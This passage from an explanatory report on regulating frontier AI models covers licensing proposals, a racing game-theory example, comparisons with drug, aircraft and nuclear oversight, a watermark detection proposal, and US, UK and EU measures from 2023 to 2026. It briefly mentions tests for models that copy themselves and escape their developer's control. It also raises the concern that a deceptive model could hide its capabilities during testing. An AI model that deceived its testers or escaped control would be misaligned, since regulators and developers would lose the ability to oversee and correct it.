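| No severe risk, but much uncertainty | Release with close monitoring, perhaps for a year, and keep the parameters from high-risk parties | An assistant that digests scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas |
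| Severe risks alongside safe uses | Release with safeguards, such as checks on customers' identity | An assistant that helps design vaccines and, without safeguards, could predict viruses that evade them |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | Keep the model secure and unreleased, or delete it | An assistant that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture |

The paper did not propose licensing the models of 2023. It argued that a license was justified only where evidence pointed to a risk of large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. It also called for reliable tests, a regulator with enough experts and a way to keep the requirements current, because a hasty law could lock in bad rules or hinder safety research.

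If governments introduced licenses, covering only release might not be enough. A model can cause harm before release if it is stolen or used internally, and a company might never release its model, preferring to sell the inventions the model produces. A license for development could therefore require good security and a risk assessment before training begins. There are precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights and most laboratories must register before they can keep certain dangerous pathogens.

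The weakest part of the plan is its definition of which models it covers, because a regulator would have to judge whether a model might be dangerous before deciding whether anyone should check it for danger. Some of the paper's authors preferred to cover any model that advanced the state of the art. As a stopgap, the paper suggested exempting models trained with fewer than about 10²⁶ operations.

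### Why a careful developer might still rush

Without a law, companies may not test thoroughly, even though a disaster would hurt them too. The usual explanation is that they are racing each other and that most of the benefit of their caution would go to other people.

Suppose two developers have finished similar models and are competing for a market worth $10 billion in profit. Each can release now, or first spend $1 billion and several months on testing. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one tests, the other releases first and takes $8 billion, leaving $2 billion. Each untested model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, or $10 billion on average. Assume for simplicity that a tested model is perfectly safe. Each developer is worth $200 billion and would lose all of it in a disaster it caused, so its average loss from releasing an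 untested model is $2 billion. The public bears the other $8 billion.

| Average result, in billions of dollars | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gains 4, B gains 4, the public loses 0 | A gains 1, B gains 6, the public loses 8 |
| A releases now | A gains 6, B gains 1, the public loses 8 | A gains 3, B gains 3, the public loses 16 |

Developer A does better by releasing now, whatever developer B does. If B tests, A gets 6 by releasing now and 4 by testing. If B doesn't test, A gets 3 by releasing now and 1 by testing. B faces the same choice, so both release now and get 3 each, although each would have got 4 if both had tested. A developer with no rival would test, because it would get 9 by testing and 8 by releasing now.

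A law that made both developers test would therefore benefit them as well as the public. That may be one reason OpenAI's Sam Altman supported licensing at a Senate hearing in May 2023. But the law has to bind both developers. If B is in another country and ignores it, A ends up with 1.

The threat of lawsuits could make developers test their models before release if each expected to pay for all the damage a disaster caused. Releasing an untested model would then lose money whatever the rival did. But if the model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, a company worth $200 billion could not pay for it. If the model instead had a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the average damage would still be $10 billion, but the company could pay in full, and the threat of a lawsuit would be enough to make it test. A race between developers therefore does not by itself justify requiring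 a check before release. The check is justified when the possible harm is too large for the company to pay for, or when victims are unlikely to win in court.

Real developers do not behave exactly like A and B. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models before release, cites a newspaper report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. Google released a chatbot to the public only after OpenAI did, but OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months. Reputation can be a strong incentive too. According to *Certified Safe*, drug companies carry out almost all recalls voluntarily, because continuing to sell a dangerous drug would do them so much harm.

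### What regulators of drugs, aircraft and reactors know

Drug regulation has been the favorite comparison. At the same Senate hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for a safety review like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Ada Lovelace Institute counted 43 submissions to a 2023 US government consultation that mentioned the agency as a model.

The FDA got its power over new drugs after a disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat, having tested only its flavor, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before inspectors had recovered the remaining stock. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused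 to approve thalidomide, which caused birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The law required the company to prove that the drug was safe, so Kelsey could refuse it without proving that it was dangerous.

Massengill's drug is an easy case, though, because a routine toxicity test would have revealed the poison. Foundation models have no equivalent test.

| Product | What the regulator checks | Main evidence |
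|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Safety and benefit for a stated use | Laboratory and animal studies, then trials on under 100 people, several hundred, and up to 3,000 |
| Aircraft | Whether a design is fit to fly | Tests of parts, load tests on the ground and flights of prototypes |
| Nuclear plants | The design, the site and the operator | Engineering analysis of possible accidents, and inspections |
| Foundation models | No agreed list | Capability evaluations and experts' attempts to misuse the model |

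The statistics behind drug trials do not apply well to testing AI models. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. This estimate holds because patients do not try to cause the side effect. People who misuse a model search for wording that makes it produce harmful output, so testers can learn little from 3,000 harmless conversations about what a determined attacker will find.

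Drug trials take years, up to two for the middle phase and one to four for the last, whereas GPT-5.1 came out three months after GPT-5. The FDA also judges a drug for particular uses, while a foundation model's users keep finding new ones. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that FDA-style approval fits finished applications best, because listing a foundation model's possible harms in advance may be impossible. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had interviewed 20 experts, agreed that the risks were poorly understood but still wanted checks on the model itself and further checks on high-risk applications. It reasoned that by the time a hospital or bank uses a model, a flaw may already have spread to everyone else who built on it.

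Nuclear plants are a better comparison for the worst AI risks, since nobody can run a trial of a meltdown. Engineers estimate the chance of one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. American regulators use a benchmark of about one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Nobody has failure rates for the parts of a neural network, so engineers can't do the same calculation for a model.

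*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme modeled on aircraft certification. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of training compute would need permission to start. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a certificate stating how the developer could release it. The scheme follows the way developers already work and would cover few models. But it depends on a complete list of requirements and on experiments that can show the model meets them, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that both are hard to produce. It also notes that developers could get around the rules by secretly using models internally.

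The aviation record is less reassuring than *Certified Safe* suggests. The paper counts only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, but a collision near Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 people. That was mainly a failure of air traffic management rather than aircraft design, so the Boeing 737 MAX is a more relevant case. American regulators certified it, relying heavily on Boeing's own account of its flight-control software, and two crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet, which they could not have done with copies of an open-weight model.

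### A detector as a condition of release

In July 2023, experts working with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, proposed a single condition of release that avoids the problem of listing every danger. Under the proposal in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., 2023), a developer would have to demonstrate a tool that reliably recognizes the model's output before releasing the model, and then offer the tool free to the public. Teachers could use it to check essays, and social media companies could use it to look for mass-produced propaganda. The rule addresses harm from scale, since a single machine-written essay does little damage but millions can make it hard to trust any writing.

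A detection requirement has to apply before release because some detection methods depend on how the model produces text. A developer can add a watermark, for example by secretly marking half of all possible tokens as favored at each step and having the model pick those slightly more often. An ordinary 200-token passage will contain about 100 favored tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7. A passage with 140 is nearly six standard deviations above that average, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. The developer can also log everything the model writes and search the log, as a plagiarism checker would. Neither method works on text the model wrote before the developer set it up.

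Knott and colleagues took as a precedent GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019 while researchers studied how to detect its output. Their detectors were about 95% accurate on texts of around 200 words, but only 74% accurate in the hardest cases, where someone had adapted the model to a particular subject. Even a detector that is wrong only 5% of the time, for both human and machine writing, would be unreliable for a teacher. If 100 of 1,000 essays were machine-written, it would correctly flag 95 of them but also flag 45 essays by honest students, so nearly a third of the flagged essays would be false positives.

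By October, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues had refined their plan in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (2023). They expected detectors that examine only the finished text to get worse as models improved, which strengthened the case for requiring developers to build detection in. They accepted that people would evade it, often by running text through a paraphrasing program, but thought searching a log of the model's output would resist this better than a watermark would. Open-weight models were a harder problem, because anyone who downloads one can run it without a log and may be able to remove the watermark.

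California has now adopted part of the idea. Since August 2, 2026, providers of generative AI with more than one million monthly users have had to put hidden markings in AI-made images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Dino Pedreschi, who co-led the 2023 proposal, also helped lead the drafting of Europe's rules on marking AI content. He and the other chairs credit the California law with helping them define and negotiate those rules, according to California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. But TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the California requirements do not cover text, so they do not help teachers identify AI-written essays. They also apply only to services with a large audience, and a provider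 does not have to show a regulator that its detector works before launching a model.

### The cost of waiting

A check before release delays good models along with bad ones. If a flaw can reach a billion people at once, so can an improvement, and a three-month delay keeps that improvement from all of them. When a developer can fix a flaw in days, a long check could easily do more harm than good.

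Whether a check before release is worth the delay depends, for disasters, on how much it lowers their probability. Suppose a three-month check costs the public $5 billion in lost benefits, and the disaster would cost $1 trillion. The check is worth it if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point (5 ÷ 1,000). In 2023 nobody could estimate a particular model's risk anywhere near that precisely. The delay may also hold back protective uses, since a model that finds software flaws for attackers can find them for the people who fix them.

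Supporters of pre-release checks can answer that uncertainty is a reason for caution, because a delay is temporary while deaths in a pandemic are permanent. That is a good reason to examine a model that might be dangerous, but a weaker reason to refuse a release when examiners have found nothing dangerous, because the same uncertainty would apply to every new model. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested starting with light approval requirements and extensive disclosure, then tightening the requirements as regulators learned which tests were informative.

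## What did Western governments ask of developers in 2023, and what did they get?

No Western government required approval for model releases in 2023. The United States collected promises from companies and then ordered the largest developers to file reports. Britain asked to test models early. The European Union added duties for foundation models to a law it had been negotiating since 2021. China went further, requiring public chatbots to pass a government security review from August 2023. In the West, the US Senate gave licensing the most serious consideration.

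### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI's Sam Altman, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Senators from both parties said that Congress had left social media alone for too long and should not repeat that mistake with AI (Hendrix, 2023). Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation before.

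Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman asked for the strongest form of oversight, a government power to refuse a release. He wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses. A model would have to pass set tests before release, for instance on whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent auditors would check the results.

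Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a product reached 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterward. Without that review, a company could still try a model on ten million people and fix what went wrong. Such a trial would help with common flaws but not with a disaster that a single user could cause.

IBM's Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. IBM saw no need for a new agency. Under pressure from Senator Lindsey Graham, Montgomery conceded that some AI tools might need a license.

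Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which models a license would cover. Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest but that a list of capabilities would be more accurate, and gave two examples: changing people's behavior or beliefs, and helping to create new biological agents. The first could have covered models already on sale, since Altman had just told Senator Josh Hawley that existing models' power to persuade people was among his greatest concerns. Yet he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for far more powerful systems than those of 2023. These answers are hard to reconcile, so even the best-known supporter of licensing left its scope unclear.

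Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, was more open to an agency but warned the witnesses that if it didn't have enough scientists, "you guys will run circles around" it.

That week, the journalist Timothy B. Lee objected in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* that nobody had worked out how such a license would operate. He also argued that American courts would probably find it unconstitutional to require a license to produce political speech with AI, because the requirement would restrain speech in advance. A license that depended on tests for biological weapons would be much easier to defend in court than one that depended on tests for persuasion.

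### A license for companies

In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for a law, reproduced in Georgetown University's AGORA database of AI policy documents as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk purposes, such as face recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, handling data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. Victims could sue, as Hawley had wanted in May.

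The senators proposed licensing companies rather than individual models. A developer with an approved testing program could presumably release its next model without seeking approval again. The senators did not say what would happen if a model failed its developer's own tests. Their proposal named GPT-4 and so covered a model already on the market, which Altman had not proposed.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023). The framework never became law. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill that would have required developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing the most advanced models. Congress had not passed that bill by December 2026.

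### The promises to the White House

The White House moved faster because it asked for less. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments. The official fact sheet, copied in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), justifies them on the grounds that companies developing new technologies are responsible for making sure their products are safe. It presents the commitments as a first step, to be followed by an executive order and legislation.

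The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about managing risks with governments, researchers and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They did not promise to tell the government about each new model or to hand over its test results. Nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept these promises.

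The July text covered only models more powerful than those then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so at first it applied to no product on sale. Eight more companies signed a September version that covered models more powerful than a company's own current best. Apple joined in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest.

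The average score was 53%. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 items (83%), Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%, while Apple satisfied four items (13%). The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Some of the items that bear on government oversight had very different results:

| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports its models' capabilities | 16 |
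| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Tests for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Has a program to detect insider threats | 1 |

Companies did best where publicity helps sales and worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper elsewhere gives that average as 22.9%, which cannot be right. Only five companies scored above zero, and none satisfied more than two of the three items, so the average could not have exceeded 21%.

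A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may guard its weights well without describing how. Some other scores are too high. The average for marking AI-made images and audio was 92%, partly because companies without image or audio models got full scores. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed anyone's behavior. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts testing GPT-4 in 2022, before the commitments were made.

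OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that earned the point for sharing information with government. They earned it by signing agreements in August 2024, more than a year after the White House ceremony, that let the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, test their models directly. The government therefore got its best access to new models through these separate agreements, while the other 14 signatories showed no sign of offering anything similar.

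### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a powerful "dual-use" foundation model, meaning one with both civilian and security uses. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences, until the department set its own definition. Companies would have to report:

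- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of safety tests, including tests for help with biological weapons, for finding and exploiting software flaws, and for self-replication

Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster's theoretical maximum reached 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster that size, running at a typical 40% of its maximum, would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations, so officials could compare what developers reported with what the machines could do.

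This was close to the training run report that Mulani and Whittlestone had proposed in June, but compulsory. It also had the weakness they had worried about. Until the government issued guidance on testing, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run, but the order did not require it to run any.

Congress had passed no AI law that Biden could use, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets presidents gather information from industry for national defense. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argued that this stretched the act beyond its purpose. The objection is stronger against some parts of the order than others. Whether a model can help make a biological weapon is plainly a defense question, but the order also mentioned tools for influencing "real or virtual events", which could include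 much ordinary advertising and politics.

The order set no safety standard for releasing a model, so a company could report an alarming result and release the model the next day. Officials sometimes described the reporting duty as if it were such a standard. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar, Carrier Management (2024) reports. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, described the duty more accurately. In remarks quoted in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, she said companies would tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model and share the safety data "so we can review it", but she did not say what the government might do after reviewing it.

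By the end of January 2024 the administration had used the act to compel developers to report, according to a White House fact sheet in the American Presidency Project archive. The law firm Baker Botts describes this first round as a pilot survey. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report each quarter on any covered work they were doing or planned to start within six months. A company with nothing to report would have to confirm that each quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

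The department had not finished the rule when Donald Trump became president again on January 20, 2025. He had campaigned against the order as a hindrance to innovation, and he revoked it that day. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, it was one entry in a long list of earlier orders that he canceled together.

Compulsory federal reporting lasted about a year and probably produced little. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the reporting threshold, so few finished models could have reached it in that time. Officials would have learned more from companies' plans for larger models, but the companies' answers were confidential. Another executive order, in June 2026, revived some of the same work but made participation voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

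### California and New York

With no federal duty left on developers, states wrote their own rules. California's legislature had already passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead of a ban.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, explains the reasoning behind the law. Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 tries to ease that choice by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state gets some means of checking what they say.

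The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside testers were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation can be fined up to $1 million.

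A developer can publish its report on a new model at release, so California officials may learn about the model at the same time as everyone else. But the law also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, about every three months, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use. Companies use their best models internally before selling them, so these summaries could reveal a dangerous capability before the public gets the model, although they cover only what the company has chosen to assess.

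The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

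Both states considered banning dangerous releases but required disclosure instead. Under either version of the ban, developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a permit, and the state could have taken them to court afterward. Neither governor would accept even that. Singer and colleagues add that Illinois has adopted a similar framework, and that California still needs stronger outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

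### Britain's testing institute

The British government decided against new AI legislation in March 2023 and told existing regulators to apply general principles in their own fields. It asked developers for access instead. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models so that the government could build better tests and understand the risks. "Priority" access might mean access after release but ahead of other researchers. The announcement did not specify how early the government would get access, or whether officials would see a model without its safeguards.

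In November, Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding. Sunak argued that companies should not mark their own homework. The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), to do its share of the testing.

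In its first months, the institute got little of what Sunak had announced. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a problem. The pledges had not specified any of this. In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing.

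Access then improved. Anthropic gave the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of that model, and then OpenAI's o1, before their release. By the end of 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, though not all of them before release. This gave it far more hands-on experience than the American reporting duty could have given anyone. Developers sometimes changed their safeguards in response to its findings, but the institute could not delay a release or insist on seeing the next model.

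The arrangement's weakness became obvious in September 2026, although the companies were not the cause. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

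Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying it was available only to a set of American organizations. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for British testing.

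The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had dropped the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies had confirmed this when the story appeared.

The American request had a sensible motive, because if a model can find serious flaws in software, each additional organization that holds it before the flaws are fixed adds some risk. But the institute was the testing body of a close ally and had more experience with such models than almost anyone. For about two and a half weeks after the request became public, Britain had no legal means of getting the access that companies had promised in 2023. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the developers of the most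 powerful models, but Stan describes the institute's access as still voluntary in September 2026. Even a British law might not have settled the matter. If it had required companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, they would have had to choose between that market and the wishes of their own government.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union was the only one of the three to turn its requests of 2023 into lasting law. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, barely dealt with foundation models. It regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and policing, so a small company that built a hiring tool on GPT-4 would have been responsible for a model it could not inspect.

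In the spring of 2023, the European Parliament added duties for the models themselves. According to Understanding AI, Parliament's version of the rules would require the developer of a foundation model to give regulators detailed information on the model's training, abilities and risks before any European company could build on it. Critics warned that American developers might avoid Europe rather than comply, leaving European companies without the best models.

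In November, with negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper, they argued that the danger lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself, so the law should regulate uses, as originally planned. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish a standard description of each model and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany also wanted to protect their own developers, Mistral (founded that April) and Aleph Alpha. They feared that heavy duties would stop these companies from catching up with American rivals.

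Their argument about uses has some force for a biased hiring tool, where the harm depends on what the employer does with it. It is much weaker for a model that can help make a weapon, because people who would misuse it will not follow the rules for high-risk applications. Supporters of the duties added that self-regulation would leave small European firms responsible for flaws in large American models.

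EU negotiators reached a compromise on the AI Act on December 8, 2023, after three days of talks. The act places light duties on all developers of general-purpose models, its term for foundation models, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 was above that threshold and no European model was then close to it, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha avoided the heavier duties at first. Most open-weight models below the threshold are exempt from the technical documentation requirements.

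The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027. For a model above the threshold, the developer must deal with the Commission at several points:

- **During or before training:** It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or learning that the model will reach it. Since developers plan their compute in advance, this notice can be due before training starts.
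- **By release:** It must have evaluated the model, reduced its systemic risks and secured its weights. It must publish a summary of the training data and have technical documentation ready for the Commission.
- **After release:** It must report serious incidents without undue delay.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that sets out the details. Developers that sign it promise to send the Commission a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model, though in some cases the full report can follow up to 15 business days later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Companies that do not sign must still obey the act and find their own way to show that they do.

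The early notice gives the Commission a legal right to know that a powerful model is coming, which no Western government had in 2022. The report is less useful for preparing, since it may arrive on the day of release. The act also requires developers to test their models, which Executive Order 14110 did not. But developers still choose most of the tests, and the Commission receives the results in confidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge how informative they are.

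For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and require a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times what California can fine for a violation.

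These powers stop short of licensing, because a developer that has completed the required paperwork can release a model without permission. The Commission has to act after release, which can work for a model on its developer's servers but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Strongest step | Compulsory? | Position in December 2026 |
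|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (US) | Licensing of developers | It would have been | Never became law |
| White House commitments (US) | Sharing of information about risks | No | Still standing, with an average score of 53% from Wang and colleagues |
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Reports before release | Yes | Ended in January 2025, after a pilot survey |
| SB 53 (California) | Reports at release, and summaries on internal use | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
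| RAISE Act (New York) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Early-access pledges and AISI (Britain) | Access before release | No | More than 30 models tested by the end of 2025, with an interruption by Washington in 2026 |
| AI Act (European Union) | Notice before release, and power to restrict or withdraw a model afterward | Yes | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

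## Was it too early to act?

Many opponents of licensing in 2023 accepted that AI might need strict rules one day, but they thought the day had not come. When they called licensing "premature", they could mean any of four things:

- The gravest risks were speculative.
- Nobody knew how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so a license would have had no standard behind it.
- Existing laws on products and their uses were enough.
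- Early rules would freeze a technology that was still changing quickly.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, and each leads to a different policy. If the risks are speculative, governments can spend their time on something else, but if the problem is a missing standard, they should pay people to develop one.

### Were the gravest risks speculative?

On May 30, 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two AI researchers, replied that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. The three argued that if the signatories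 believed existing systems or their immediate successors could wipe out humanity, they should shut down their data centers, and that otherwise harms already happening deserved priority.

This is a good objection to making extinction the center of AI policy, but a weaker one to examining models before release. Lazar and colleagues also wrote that any given harm was likely to come much earlier from people misusing AI than from an AI acting on its own, and misuse was a central concern of Anderljung and colleagues. Lazar and colleagues even endorsed the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before they have proof of it.

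Narayanan later took a stronger position. In a 2024 book, he and Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that estimating the probability of such risks was not meaningful because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote the passage and reply that a clean record can be badly misleading. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Nine safe flights can't rule out even a high risk, since a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight would still have about a 5% chance (0.72⁹) of completing nine in a row.

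Critics of any new technology can imagine a disaster that the past does not rule out. A forecast deserves more weight if it describes how the harm would happen and researchers can check whether causing it that way is becoming easier. The 2023 forecasts about biological weapons and cyberattacks met both conditions.

### A license with no standard behind it

Timothy B. Lee made a strong early case in Understanding AI in May 2023 that nobody was ready to license AI models. He pointed out that a chatbot can produce bad medical advice, bigoted remarks and instructions for crimes, and that members of Congress would fight over how much of this should keep a product off the market. Tests might also fail on the models that worried people most, because a model that is good at deceiving people could appear less capable than it was.

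Lee also doubted that examiners would test the right thing. Hobbyists had just begun to wrap language models in programs such as Auto-GPT, which let a model make plans and carry them out. These programs worked badly in 2023, but a model that is harmless in a chat window might be dangerous as part of such a system. Lee suggested that Congress wait a year or two before passing a major bill. Meanwhile, it could fund research on AI's harms and create an agency, modeled on the one that investigates plane crashes, to look for security weaknesses in power plants, pipelines and similar systems.

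In November 2023, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warned that without clear guidance, officials would interpret "dangerous capabilities" differently. It favored outside audits under government oversight and reports of harmful incidents, which would let officials learn about risks without a drastic increase in staff. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* concluded that a simple copy of the drug approval process would suit frontier AI poorly.

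The history of drug regulation also provides the best reply. Congress required safety evidence for new drugs in 1938, ten years before British researchers published the streptomycin trial, usually regarded as the first modern randomized drug trial. Regulators started with crude tests and demanded better ones as scientists developed them. Waiting for good tests would have left Americans exposed to more drugs like Massengill's.

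But those regulators could start from routine toxicity tests, and foundation models had no equivalent in 2023. Lee's objection was therefore a sound argument against giving regulators the power to refuse releases. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to give notice and file reports, which they can do without an agreed pass mark.

### Existing law, and Italy's test of it

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed regulating the products consumers use rather than the raw models. Those products already have to obey consumer protection law and the safety rules of fields such as finance and medicine, they explained, so regulators should enforce those rules. *Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI* (2023) summarizes this advice, which they gave the US government with colleagues at Stanford.

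Because criminals ignore product rules, Kapoor and Narayanan recommended countering them by protecting their targets. Someone spreading disinformation usually needs a social media platform, and a hacker needs flawed software. Governments could spend more on cybersecurity and push platforms to strengthen their defenses. This has the great advantage of working against any model, including foreign and unregistered ones.

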